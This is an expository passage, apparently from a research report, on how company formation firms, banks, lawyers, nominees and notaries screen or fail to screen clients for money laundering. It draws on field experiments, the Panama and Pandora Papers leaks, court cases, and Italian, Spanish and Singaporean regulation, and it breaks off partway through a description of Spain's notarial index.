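Mentioning penalties had no significant effect on offers without documents either, and it may have driven away some firms that would otherwise have asked for proper documents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, found that firms that read about penalties were less likely to reply and less likely to comply. Allred and colleagues saw the same pattern in tax havens, where the share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 39.8% to 23.6% and the share that didn't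 reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%.

American firms reacted more when the email mentioned the tax authority, the IRS. Offers without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, a statistically significant drop. The email's claim about the IRS was false, as Sharman acknowledges in *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the study. But American firms deal with the IRS every year, whereas the FATF has no power over an individual provider. A customer's remark about the FATF doesn't change the chance that anyone will discover a bad approval, and the calculation of when checking is worthwhile depends on that chance. The emails are therefore weak evidence about what real inspections and fines would do.

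Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of providers can be bribed, because the share asking for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2% when the email promised extra money. But the share offering to proceed without documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though this could be chance. Including offers that required only uncertified documents, 23.6% of the emails that promised extra money produced a substandard offer, compared with 25.1% of the placebo emails. The money may have made some strict firms less strict, but it also seems to have put off some lax ones, and it did not make a substandard offer easier to get.

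### Shopping for a provider

Findley and colleagues calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers him an untraceable company, meaning one he can get without showing any identity document. If 5% of all approaches produce such an offer, the count is 20. The count was 12 for the whole international experiment, 11.5 for the low-risk consultant, 11.3 for the procurement adviser and 18.5 for the man from the Muslim charity.

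Tax havens did better than rich countries, contrary to their reputations. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. Firms in the United States that specialize in forming companies did worse than those in any other country except Kenya. In eight countries, including Jersey, the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, no provider offered a company without documents. However, providers in some of these countries may have received as few as 25 emails in total. Even if one provider in ten were willing, there would be a 7% chance that 25 emails would produce no such offer.

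If every provider in a rich country is equally likely to say yes, an average of 7.8 approaches per offer means a customer must send 22 emails to be 95% sure of getting one. On the same assumption, he needs 74 in tax havens. He can send that many emails in a few days at almost no cost, and a provider who refuses him has no routine way to warn the next one.

One provider's refusal therefore does very little to stop a customer. If half of the lax providers in rich countries reformed, a customer would have to send an average of 15.6 emails there to find a lax one, up from 7.8. Supervisors would have to inspect many firms to achieve this. When applicants can choose their approver and try again after a refusal, the rule is only about as strict as the most lenient approver they can find.

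Shopping around would be riskier for a customer if the providers who turned him down also reported him. If one in twenty did so, a customer who wrote to 25 providers would have a 72% chance of being reported at least once. A few firms in the experiment threatened to go to the police. But most providers didn't answer, and a report about an invented name and a free email account might not lead investigators to the customer.

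A customer willing to send a forged or borrowed passport would need about four attempts rather than 12. When Allred and colleagues also counted offers that required only uncertified documents, about a quarter of all emails produced an offer below the international standard.

The researchers measured whether the police could later trace a company's owner, so even a perfect score would not mean that providers keep criminals out. A firm that obtained a certified passport from the procurement adviser counted as fully compliant and could still have set up a company for him. The score did not reflect whether anyone asked how he had made his money, or would have turned him away because of the answer.

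### Strict havens and lax rich countries

Tax havens did better on the stricter measure too. In Allred and colleagues' data, 36.5% of emails to firms in tax havens led to a request for certified documents, compared with about 13% in OECD countries and 9.6% in developing countries. In *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries*, a chapter of their book on the experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) attribute this to an international campaign against tax havens that began in the late 1990s. The small havens depend on selling companies, so they can't ignore a threat to blacklist them as easily as the United States can.

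Rich countries did worse on the Dodgy Shopping Count than countries with far less money to spend on supervision, so cost is not a convincing excuse. Several countries that regulate their providers had almost perfect records, which suggests that governments can make firms ask for documents when they want to.

Allred and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with the FATF's evaluations of their countries at the time. A country's rating on client checks predicted almost none of the variation between firms, and its rating on whether the authorities can find a company's owner predicted less than 4%. The FATF's 2024 scores for gatekeeper laws could predict providers' behaviour just as poorly.

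The emails are now about fifteen years old, and Britain and the European Union have since tightened their rules on company ownership. Findley (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 requests. It also compares the results with changes in the law between 1990 and 2015. The early findings link offshore centres' good performance in the first round to the tightening of their ownership laws. That fits the outside-pressure explanation, but a correlation can't separate the effect of the new laws from that of the scrutiny that came with them. The old American figures may be less out of date than the European ones, because American firms that form companies still have no general duty to check their clients.

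The researchers also stopped writing once a provider had stated its requirements, so a firm that asked for nothing in its first email might have demanded a passport before filing the papers. Earlier work makes this unlikely. Sharman (2010), in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, tried to form real companies without proving his identity and then to open bank accounts for them. He approached 54 firms in 2009, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*. Allred and colleagues report that he followed 45 of them to the final step and formed three companies, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. They also report that no firm changed its requirements along the way. Providers said in interviews that they prefer to ask for everything at once, because mixed messages annoy customers and slow the sale.

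A sample drawn from web searches probably understates the problem. It misses firms that avoid publicity, and Allred and colleagues suspect those firms are more willing to break the rules.

### Banks and their routines

A shell company is of limited use for moving money until it has a bank account. Banks have compliance departments and face much larger fines than company formation firms, so one might expect them to be better at telling risky customers from safe ones. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Banking bad?*, an article in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

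This time the researchers formed a dozen real companies. They sent 5,000 banks with international connections more than 15,000 emails asking for corporate accounts, and randomly varied each company's risk and claimed revenue. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), a news report on an early version of the study, gives the details. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption risk, a company and a trust from Pakistan represented terrorism risk, and companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented secrecy. Australian and New Zealand companies served as the baseline. The companies claimed annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

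The banks asked the company from Papua New Guinea only slightly more questions than the Australian one, and they tried no harder to win a customer with $30 million in revenue than one with $500,000. A bank that weighed risk against reward would have responded more to both differences. In the abstract published with the data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, the researchers call banks "moderately responsive to risk" but not to reward, and describe the effects as small.

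In the early version, as ICIJ reported it, terrorism risk led banks to refuse more inquiries and leave more unanswered. But when a company suggested terrorism or secrecy, banks tended to accept or reject it outright instead of investigating further, as the rules required. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's passport would have been enough.

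Findley and colleagues compared three explanations. If banks weighed costs and benefits, both risk and revenue should have mattered. Behavioural economics, which studies systematic errors of judgement, fits some of the results but in some cases predicts larger effects than the researchers found. The researchers lean towards the third explanation, that banks follow habits and standard procedures, which the researchers call "organizational scripts". An employee who receives an enquiry about a new account might look up the standard reply and send it. The company's home country and earnings would then make little difference, because the employee could follow the procedure without considering them.

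If a bank runs on routines, a higher fine would change nothing until someone rewrote the procedure. Managers may well do that when fines rise, so the incentive calculation could still describe how the bank sets its routine, even if it doesn't describe how an employee handles one email.

The evidence for routines is indirect, though, because the researchers inferred them from weak responses to risk and reward and did not watch bank staff handle enquiries. The results may have more mundane explanations. Banks may not believe revenue figures in a stranger's email, or they may wait to assess risk until a customer has filled in an application. The second explanation is a more serious objection here than it was for company formation, because opening a corporate account usually takes several steps after the first enquiry.

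Routine can help, because a firm that asks every customer for a certified passport will also ask the corrupt one, even if nobody there suspects him. Many of the stricter firms in tax havens may work this way. But a firm can't use a fixed procedure to judge whether a particular client's story makes sense.

### Thirteen New York law firms

Lawyers can learn more about a client in a meeting than from an email. To see how they would use that information, the campaign group Global Witness sent an undercover investigator to meet lawyers for *Lowering the Bar* (2016). He posed as an adviser to an African minister of mines who wanted to buy a New York townhouse, and perhaps a jet and a yacht, without his name appearing. He told the lawyers that the money came from companies seeking mining rights, and in some meetings called it "grey money" or "black money". He told one firm that the minister's salary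 was about that of an American teacher.

Lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms suggested anonymous companies or trusts to hide the minister's ownership. Two lawyers also described passing the money through their law firm's client account, where the bank would check the firm rather than the minister. A lawyer at another firm mentioned that some people use small banks, which ask for less detail about who owns the money. One lawyer ended the meeting and declined even to recommend a colleague, and a second firm later said by email that it could not help.

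CBS News, which broadcast the footage, reported that the investigator phoned 50 firms experienced in protecting private wealth and obtained meetings at 13, so the firms he visited were not a random sample. Some of the other 37 may have been suspicious, and others just busy. The 12 firms that made suggestions are 92% of those he visited but only 24% of those he called.

No firm took the minister on as a client. All the lawyers who made suggestions said they would need to do further checks first, and the visits can't show how thorough those checks would have been. But the investigator had already received useful advice, and a check made when a firm accepts a client comes too late to prevent that. A real minister whom the firm later refused could have taken the idea of a Delaware company owned by an offshore trust to a less careful provider.

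One of the lawyers, James Silkenat, was president of the American Bar Association (ABA) at the time. He and a colleague had told the investigator they would need to know more and to make sure no crimes had been committed. Their lawyer replied to Global Witness that the two had acted responsibly, and pointed out that the ABA's voluntary guidelines call for client checks only when a lawyer accepts a client or afterwards. He supplied an opinion from the legal ethics scholar Stephen Gillers, who agreed that nobody expects such checks at a first meeting. The two also said they had found the investigator untrustworthy, had mentioned the meeting to a member of their firm's management committee soon afterwards, and would never have accepted him as a client.

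Two other ethics professors consulted by Global Witness, William Simon and John Leubsdorf, concluded that Silkenat and his colleague had broken no ethics rules, but that three lawyers at other firms had failed in their professional duties by offering advice with "scant effort" to find out whether the plan was legal. They conceded that the rules were ambiguous and that other lawyers might disagree, and they recommended that the ban on assisting crime explicitly cover prospective clients. Some of the lawyers were disciplined. General Counsel News' *Another N.Y. Lawyer Censured After 60 Minutes Sting Report* describes the public censure of a second New York lawyer whom the investigator had filmed.

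## Leaked files: unidentified owners and directors who lent their names

An undercover customer learns how a firm answers an enquiry, but not how it treats a long-standing client. Leaked files reveal more about this because they contain emails that partners, staff and bankers wrote to one another without expecting outsiders to read them. The best known are the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panama City law firm that sold shell companies around the world. A source gave them to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). More than 100 news organizations began publishing stories from them in April 2016.

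Leaks are a poor basis for statistics. Reporters search them for famous names and scandals, and the firms whose files leak are not a random sample of the industry. Nobody has counted the clients Mossack Fonseca turned away. Much of what the files record was legal, and ICIJ's *Global Banks Team with Law Firms To Help the Wealthy Hide Assets* acknowledges that many of the companies the firm set up for banks' customers had legitimate uses. Leaked emails are much better evidence of how people inside a firm reasoned about a doubtful client, which experiments and inspections cannot easily capture.

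### Companies without a known owner

On 9 March 2016, Mossack Fonseca discovered that someone had copied its records. According to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, which draws on a second leak of documents from 2016 and 2017, staff put aside their usual work of forming companies and tried to find out who owned the ones they had already formed. Two months later, they still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of the firm's 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands and 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, which is more than 27,000 companies in total.

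These figures cover all the firm's active companies in two places, so they don't depend on which stories the reporters chose. They don't show how many of the owners were criminals. A banker or lawyer may have known who each owner was, but an investigator who asked the firm that formed the company would not have found out.

In late March 2016, shortly before the first stories appeared, the firm told ICIJ that it conducted "thorough due diligence on all new and prospective clients". Its lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, later explained that by "clients" the firm meant the lawyers, bankers and accountants who ordered the companies, not the people who ended up owning them. She said the firm had always known what it was required to know about the owners. Under that definition, the firm could have checked every client thoroughly and still not known who owned most of its companies. But the FATF standard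 requires a provider to identify the beneficial owner, so checking only the banker who placed the order omits the most important check.

The firm struggled to get owners' names when it asked years later. A Swiss wealth adviser who acted for 80 of the companies wrote in March 2017 that she could no longer find one of her clients. A Florida lawyer complained that the firm kept asking for more documents, sometimes a day after its last request, and that this made them all look like amateurs. Owners with a strong reason to keep their companies were more helpful. When authorities in the British Virgin Islands demanded proof of who owned a company belonging to Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, his aides sent an electricity bill. The firm could have asked every owner for such papers before forming the company, when it could still refuse.

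In one case, the firm suggested that an accountant in Uruguay handwrite and backdate a document, so that the firm would appear to have had accurate ownership information from the beginning for a company belonging to the family of Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri. The accountant refused, reportedly warning that a handwriting expert would easily expose the document, and the firm dropped the idea. A spokesman for a Macri family company said that the president's father had declared his ownership. If the accountant had agreed, an inspector who checked only that the required documents were present would have found the file complete.

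The firm's staff also knew that their method might be illegal. In April 2016, the Seychelles financial regulator asked who owned some of the 5,379 active companies that the firm had formed there. In many cases, the firm had let outside lawyers vouch for the owner's identity and reputation. Josette Roquebert, a senior director, called this "a gray area" in an internal email and wrote that it could breach Seychelles law. Months later, auditors from the country's financial crime agency concluded that the local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations and did not regularly monitor its high-risk, politically connected clients.

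### How banks and the firm relied on each other

Mossack Fonseca rarely dealt directly with the owners of the companies it registered. A wealthy customer would ask a bank or lawyer for a company, and this intermediary would order one from the firm. More than 500 banks, including their subsidiaries and branches, registered nearly 15,600 companies with it. The FATF standard lets a gatekeeper rely on a check by another regulated professional, but the gatekeeper must obtain the owner's identity immediately and remains responsible if the check was inadequate. Mossack Fonseca often relied on the intermediary without finding out who the owner was.

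The weakness of this arrangement became obvious at a meeting in Zurich in September 2010. The Swiss bank UBS, under threat of prosecution in the United States for helping customers evade tax, wanted to stop dealing in shell companies. Its representatives told Mossack Fonseca that the law firm was responsible for identifying the owners of the companies behind secret accounts. An employee of the firm replied that it did not know who owned some of the companies because UBS had withheld the names. A UBS executive then accused the firm of violating Swiss money-laundering rules and threatened to report it.

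UBS later told ICIJ that it had known the beneficial owners in all cases. Even if this is true, UBS was relying on the law firm to take responsibility for the companies, and the firm did so without having the owners' names, relying on UBS to know them.

To settle the dispute with UBS, Mossack Fonseca agreed to take over administering the companies and to deal with their owners directly. It also accepted what an internal email called "DD light", meaning much less documentation about who the owners were and why they wanted a company. UBS could now keep the customers' bank accounts while putting some distance between itself and their companies, and Mossack Fonseca gained the business of running those companies. The firm reached similar agreements with Credit Suisse and HSBC.

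An invented example shows how much protection such reliance can remove. Suppose a client must pass a bank, a lawyer and a company formation firm, and each would catch half of all bad clients if it checked independently. Only one bad client in eight would get past all three. If the lawyer and the formation firm accept the bank's decision without checking, half of the bad clients get through, although each file still shows three approvals. If the bank also relies on the others to check, every bad client gets through.

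The French bank Société Générale had bought companies with bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificates, and would not tell Mossack Fonseca who owned them. The firm agreed not to ask for due diligence documents. Because of the risk, it charged higher fees for "the special flexible service that we are providing (without much due diligence)", much as Hamdani's theory predicts. Société Générale denied that it had asked the firm to bypass any requirement and said it knew the owner of every company.

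### A warning about Rami Makhlouf

Mossack Fonseca could also set aside its own doubts about a client because it relied on a bank. It had set up companies since at least 1996 for Rami Makhlouf, a billionaire who handled money for the Syrian dictator Bashar Assad. Makhlouf used the companies to hold accounts at HSBC. The US Treasury ordered his assets frozen in 2008. In February 2011, with Syria close to civil war, the firm debated whether to keep him as a client and contacted HSBC about its concerns, but HSBC did not see a problem.

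Christoph Zollinger, one of the firm's partners, wrote that if HSBC's head office in England had no issue with Makhlouf, "then I think we can also accept him". He described the case against Makhlouf as rumours, without facts or pending investigations. The firm also noted that competitors would take the business if it refused. It later ended the relationship.

The firm did not need to discover anything about Makhlouf before acting, because the American order against him was more than two years old. The partners treated HSBC's acceptance of him as a reason to discount what they already knew. The bank's judgement was poor evidence, because in 2012 HSBC agreed to pay the United States $1.9 billion and admitted that it had wilfully failed to conduct proper due diligence, though the admission did not concern Makhlouf in particular. HSBC told ICIJ that the allegations were historical and predated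 its reforms. Mossack Fonseca replied that a provider does not have to reject clients merely because they are politically exposed, and that what matters is proper risk analysis. The FATF rules don't ban such clients either.

The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss. If Mossack Fonseca alone had refused, it might have lost a fee and Makhlouf might still have had a company. But he would have had to explain himself to a new firm while his name was in the news.

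### What exposure cost the firm

Mossack Fonseca's clients reported that banks were refusing to process payments to the firm, and it closed its offices in the Isle of Man, Jersey and Hong Kong. Its founders, Jürgen Mossack and Ramón Fonseca, spent several months in jail in 2017 before they were released on bail, and the firm shut for good about a year later. A provider that expected this outcome would have had strong reason to check its clients, but it would also have had to expect a leak. Leaks are rare, and a supervisor cannot arrange one.

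The clients were mostly angry about the leak itself. A Uruguayan financial planner told the firm that "the main purpose of this type of structures has been broken: confidentiality". Customers punished the firm for failing to protect their secrets, and some also resented its late attempts to identify them, so a competitor would have learned to invest in computer security. This fits the doubt about whether reputation is a useful incentive for company formation firms.

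Most of the clients' companies did not have to close when the firm did. The firm renamed its operation in Samoa and moved clients in Panama to another business, Orbis Legal Services, which hired some of its employees. Other clients left for providers in Guernsey, Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands. OCCRP's *Inside the Fall of Mossack Fonseca* (2018) describes how the firm, when it finally told the Swiss adviser with 80 companies to go elsewhere, pointed her to a list of 67 other providers in the Seychelles that offered the same services. Some of these providers may have asked her better questions, but Mossack Fonseca's files can't show whether they did.

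The Mossack Fonseca group may yet recover part of its loss through insurance. In a ruling reported in December 2026, a Panamanian court ordered the insurer ASSA to pay three of the group's companies about $32 million in a dispute over a policy and the harm done by the leak, according to Crítica's *Juzgado condena a ASSA a pagar $32 millones* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá's *Tribunal condena a ASSA a pagar $32 millones por caso Mossack Fonseca* (2026) puts the insurance cover at $15.1 million and says most of the rest is interest and costs. The first-instance ruling came a decade after the leak, so the firm could hardly have counted on the money.

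Insurance of this kind still weakens the incentive to check. In the earlier invented example, if an insurer covered half of the provider's penalty, the chance of exposure needed to make checking worthwhile would rise from 42% to 84%.

### The acquittals in Panama

Prosecutors in Panama charged the firm's founders and former employees with money laundering, arguing that they had created companies which criminals later used. The case covered bribes paid by the German company Siemens and the Brazilian "Lava Jato" ("car wash") scandal, in which contractors bribed politicians and executives at the state oil company. ICIJ's *Panama Papers trial concludes with all defendants absolved of money laundering charge* reports that Judge Baloísa Marquínez acquitted all 28 defendants on 28 June 2024. Fonseca had died the month before.

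Much of the case failed because of how evidence was handled. Prosecutors had submitted electronic records from the firm's servers on paper. JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in "Panama Papers" and "Car wash" cases* (2024) explains that these did not meet the standards for chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and how they kept it unaltered. ABC News' *Judge acquits 28 people accused in Panama Papers case* quotes the judge's finding that the other evidence was "not sufficient and conclusive". Carlos Barsallo, a Panamanian lawyer who once led the local chapter of Transparency International, called this a blunder by the prosecutors, because the authorities had collected many of the documents at the firm's own offices.

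Barsallo also gave two legal reasons in ICIJ's *Panama's new president labels Panama Papers a 'hoax'* (2024). First, misappropriation was not among the 36 crimes whose proceeds Panama's laundering law covered. Second, the wrongdoing in the Siemens case was not public when the firm served the clients, so nobody could reasonably have expected the firm to know about it. He said the judge accepted that the firm had done its due diligence.

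An appeal court upheld the acquittals on 10 August 2026, as La Estrella de Panamá's *Tribunal Superior confirma sentencia absolutoria en caso de Panamá Papers* (2026) reported three days later. Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. The judges again found faults in the chain of custody. They also held that the prosecution had not shown that Mossack and Fonseca knew the money came from corruption in Brazil. Several witnesses had testified that the firm habitually signed blank documents and skipped due diligence, but the court found this insufficient to prove money laundering. It held that trading in companies is not a crime, even when done by a dedicated team.

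An acquittal for laundering does not mean that the firm did its checks properly. The Seychelles audit concluded that one of the firm's offices had not, and the appeal judges did not need to find that the witnesses were wrong. But where a conviction requires proof that the approver knew about the crime, a firm gains a legal advantage by never asking where the money came from, because prosecutors then have little evidence that it knew.

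German prosecutors had more success with a different charge. A Cologne court convicted Zollinger, the partner who had been willing to accept Makhlouf, of aiding and abetting tax evasion. ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted* puts the tax loss at about $15 million and the sentence at one year and nine months, on probation. At a hearing in March 2026, Zollinger's lawyers read a statement that he accepted the consequences, according to ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers*. His conviction came more than ten years after the firm's records leaked, much longer than the three-month delay that weakened screening in Cole and colleagues' experiment.

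### An IT worker with 184 British firms

Unlike Mossack Fonseca's partners, many people who sign company papers can't refuse a client. The Pandora Papers, a later leak of almost 12 million files, contain unusually detailed records of how these people work. ICIJ and its partners first reported on the leak in 2021. The files include documents from Alpha Consulting, a corporate service provider in the Seychelles.

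Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets*, an investigation with the BBC and the Seychelles Broadcasting Corporation, identified 927 British firms that 32 nominees linked to Alpha had set up for hidden owners. The nominees included Alpha's office administrator, its cleaner, freelancers and some companies. Luther Denis, one of the freelancers, worked in IT for a waste and pest control business and had never been to Britain. He had fronted 184 British firms in six years and received $250 a month for signing their papers. If he received that amount throughout, he earned about $98 per firm.

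The public register listed Denis as the partner responsible for managing each firm he registered. On the day he registered a firm, he typically signed confidential agreements that passed control to its real owner, and an undated letter of resignation. Whoever held the letter could fill in a date and remove him. "We only sign papers but we do not take the decisions," he told reporters.

One firm he fronted bought an oil tanker, the *Delfi*, two months after the ship lost its certificate of seaworthiness. He resigned in March 2019. That November, the tanker ran aground at a beach near Odesa and leaked oil. Ukrainian courts ordered the firm to pay a total of 10.3 million hryvnias for the clean-up and salvage. Reporters could not establish whether it paid, and the British register lists the firm as dissolved. A spokesperson for the hidden owner said that another company had chartered the ship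 and was responsible for its condition.

Another firm sold a heart remedy online with an endorsement attributed to a German cardiologist, who told reporters that someone had stolen his identity. Hungarian regulators bought some of the pills and traced the sale to the British firm. Its papers listed Denis as general partner, but the confidential agreements showed that a Russian advertising entrepreneur controlled it.

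Unlike Mossack Fonseca, Alpha seems to have known who many of its clients were. The leaked files contained copies of passports and other identity papers, which let reporters name the owners behind 60 of Denis's firms. A provider that collects passports meets, or nearly meets, the test that Findley and colleagues used in their email experiment. But the passports stayed in private files in the Seychelles while the public register showed an IT worker's name, and having them doesn't seem to have led Alpha to ask what the firms were doing.

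Alpha's founder, Victoria Valkovskaya, said that using nominees was neither new nor illegal and that the agency was not responsible for what the firms did. She said that much of the reporters' information was new to her and that Alpha had promptly put it into a suspicious transaction report. She added that the agency tried its best to report suspicious activity but had no forensic unit and could rely only on public records and the press. Finance Uncovered does not suggest that Denis or anyone else connected to Alpha acted illegally by fronting the firms or took part in running them.

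The reporters chose their three main examples for being controversial, and most of the 927 firms may have done nothing wrong. Denis argued that a rich person may want discretion without having anything to hide from the law.

British law made the arrangement attractive. Since 2016, most companies have had to name the people who really control them, but limited partnerships in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were exempt. In 2017, after the government had closed other loopholes, a newsletter circulated among formation agents said these partnerships would stay exempt. Nominees linked to Alpha then helped set up 832 of them in six years, one in five of those registered. In November 2022 the Labour politician Margaret Hodge called for an end to the exemption, but a minister refused, arguing that such a partnership is not a legal person and so cannot have an owner. Elspeth Berry, an expert on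 partnership law at Nottingham Trent University, called this "complete nonsense", since somebody always controls a firm.

Banks had reacted to an earlier rule in the same way. In 2005, the European Union began requiring them to withhold tax on accounts held by individuals, but not on those held by companies. Banks helped create 1,814 companies through Mossack Fonseca that year, up from 543 two years earlier.

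### Knowledge, power and something to lose

A signature like Denis's meets a formal requirement but does not protect against a bad decision. He did not know what the firms were doing, had no power to stop them, and had little reason to fear the result. These are separate problems, and solving one may leave the others unsolved or even make them worse.

Denis sometimes asked Alpha about the businesses that used his name. "They always told me it would be ok," he said, and he had no independent way to check. More information would have helped him decide whether to keep signing, but he still could not have stopped the purchase of a tanker, because the agreements had already given that decision to someone else. If he had objected, the owner could have dated his resignation and appointed another nominee.

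Mossack Fonseca's partners, by contrast, could refuse any client and had a valuable firm to lose, but they had arranged their business so that they often did not learn who the client was. Giving such people more authority would change nothing. They would have to obtain the owner's name and the company's purpose before approving it, and someone would have to check that they had.

A signatory may also know of a problem and be able to refuse, yet see no reason to. Valkovskaya said that Alpha's clients indemnified the nominees, promising to cover any losses the nominees suffered. A nominee who trusts that promise has less reason to read what he signs, even though it may be worth little if the client disappears and can't spare him a prison sentence.

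Punishing the person who signed can work if that person was able to check and refuse. If the signatory could do neither, punishment can be unfair, and it mainly raises the price of the service, since the real owner can pay a little more to recruit someone else. Randolf Samson, the head of the Seychelles financial regulator, said that it had taken strong enforcement action over cases in which drivers and cleaners signed documents without understanding them.

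### Singapore's nominee directors

Singapore has tried to hold nominee directors accountable without having to prove that they knew about a crime. Every company there must have at least one director who lives in the country, so foreign owners often pay a resident to fill the post. In August 2023, police arrested ten foreigners in a money-laundering case that came to involve more than S$3 billion in assets. All ten went to prison, and prosecutors also charged nominee directors.

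Singapore's Companies Act makes it an offence for a director to fail to use reasonable diligence. The prosecution can therefore use a nominee's ignorance against him, by arguing that he never looked at the accounts or asked what the company did. It does not have to prove that he knew whose money was in the company. The appeal in Panama depended partly on the difficulty of proving such knowledge.

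Singapore's Corporate Service Providers Act 2024, in force since June 2025, extends responsibility to the firms that supply nominees. Businesses that provide corporate services in or from Singapore must register with the state, and a provider that breaches its anti-money-laundering duties can be fined up to S$100,000. Nobody may act as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered provider has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper. Related changes to company law require nominees to tell the companies register that they are nominees and who nominated them, although the public can see only that they are nominees.

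A provider in Singapore that recruited its cleaner as a director would now have to justify the choice, and a bank that looked up the company would know to ask whom she was acting for. Both should make it harder to hide an owner behind someone else's name. The law does less to help a nominee refuse. A nominee who asks questions and dislikes the answers may be unable to resign, because the Companies Act makes a director's resignation invalid unless at least one director who lives in Singapore remains. The owner may also ask the provider for a more compliant replacement. Whether the owner gets one depends on whether the provider treats the nominee's wish to leave as a warning about the client or simply replaces her.

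## Notaries: reporting statistics and official evaluations

A civil-law notary can stop the sale of a flat, at least until the parties find another notary, whereas Luther Denis could not have stopped his firm from buying the tanker. The notary sees the price and the parties before signing, and has a valuable public office to lose. If a required sign-off works for any gatekeeper, it should work for notaries. Official figures and evaluations from Italy and Spain suggest that notaries do much better than lawyers, though they contain far more evidence about reporting than about refusing.

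### Two reports for every Italian notary

Italy's financial intelligence unit, the UIF, received a record 162,058 suspicious transaction reports in 2025. According to UIF's *Segnalazioni di operazioni sospette* (2026), 10,399 of them came from the professions, and notaries filed exactly 10,000 of those, or 96%. Notaries filed 4,883 reports in the first half of 2026, 3.2% fewer than a year earlier, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anti-money laundering*. The total from all sources rose 11.6% to 90,200 over the same period, mainly because of two online banks.

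The gap between the professions is even wider per head. The table combines the UIF's figures with the numbers of professionals in *Informe de Evaluación Mutua de Italia (2026)* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026), a summary of the FATF's latest evaluation of Italy.

| Italy, 2025 | Members | Reports | Reports per 1,000 members | Median days to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notaries | 4,992 | 10,000 | 2,003 | 10 |
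| Accountants | 120,000 | 275 | 2.3 | 62 |
| Lawyers | 117,370 | 27 | 0.2 | 26 |

The accountants' reports include some from employment consultants, and another 19 reports came from group practices, including law firms. Neither detail makes much difference to the overall pattern.

Notaries also seem to report for different reasons than banks. In the second half of 2025, 85% of the professions' reports began with behaviour that someone found suspicious, and only 0.1% with an automatic alert. For banks and the post office, the shares were 6.5% and 34%. Notaries file nearly all of the professions' reports, so the professions' figures largely describe them. Just over half of the professions' reports concerned property deals and a third concerned company transactions, the two kinds of business for which launderers most need a notary.

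This is encouraging after the email experiments, in which banks seemed to follow the same script for every customer. But the person filing a report chooses its category from a list, and ticking "suspicious behaviour" doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the case.

### The FATF's 2026 evaluation of Italy

FATF evaluators visited Italy in June and July 2025. *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, which the FATF published on 23 April 2026, rates Italy higher on law than on practice. It rates the rules for gatekeepers and their supervision "compliant" or "largely compliant", but rates the effectiveness of supervision and prevention outside the financial sector only "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

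Among the non-financial businesses and professions, only notaries and auditors showed a firm grasp of the risks, according to *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026), a news report on the FATF's evaluation of Italy. Curcio, in *Anti-money laundering, notaries remain guardians of legality and integrity of the system*, adds that the FATF credited the notaries' professional body with training its members, issuing guidance and helping to assess the country's risks. The FATF also noted that notaries' reports had become better and more timely.

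Lawyers and estate agents tended to rely on banks to notice and report suspicious transactions. *Italia promossa dal GAFI ma con riserve* (Carile and Martino, 2026) describes them as too dependent on the banks' checks and poor at detecting risk themselves. Their reliance is understandable, because a bank has specialist staff and has usually examined the client first.

But a bank and a lawyer see different things. The bank may see €900,000 arrive from a company account, while the lawyer knows why the buyer wants a second company between himself and the flat. If the lawyer leaves it to the bank to detect laundering, nobody examines the buyer's reason. The bank may also be relying on the lawyer, as UBS and Mossack Fonseca relied on each other.

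Fear of swift punishment probably doesn't explain why Italian notaries report so much more than lawyers do. The Guardia di Finanza, a police force that specializes in financial crime, supervises notaries, lawyers and estate agents. Carile and Martino write that several years can pass between inspections, even of high-risk businesses, and that the finance ministry can take about two years to impose a penalty. Lawyers face the same supervisor and the same delays, so these can't explain the difference.

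Notaries have also become more important as a source of information. Italy suspended its register of beneficial owners in October 2024, after corporate service providers and their trade groups challenged it in court, and even the police lost access. The ordinary business register lists shareholders but not voting rights or other forms of control, so investigators have had to ask banks, professionals and foreign authorities about ownership. Curcio reports that the authorities turn to notaries for accurate information on legal ownership. But if the legal owner is a nominee, the notary's records may lead only to the nominee.

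### How Spain searches across deeds

A notary may have no reason to suspect a deal that is part of a larger scheme. Suppose a man forms twelve companies in a month, each at a different notary's office and with a different pensioner as director. Each notary sees one small company and one elderly director with valid papers. Only someone who compares the deeds would notice the pattern.

Spain has built a system for making such comparisons. Gomá Lanzón (2021), a Madrid notary who led the European notaries' working group on money laundering, describes it in *Meccanismo di prevenzione del riciclaggio e delle frodi fiscali in Spagna*. The system works in five steps.

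1. The notary's office codes each deed by type, of which there are about 389, and enters the parties, the property and other details in a computer index. Offices send their entries every fifteen days, and the profession has been trying to shorten the delay.
2. The notaries' central index combines the entries. It covers every deed since January 2004. By February 2017 it contained about 109 million documents, 35 million individuals and 3 million companies and other legal entities.
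3. A central prevention unit within the General Council of Notaries searches the index. Some alerts concern a single deal, for instance because of where a party lives or how the buyer paid. Others concern sequences over time, such as repeated company formations, liquidations or early mortgage repayments.
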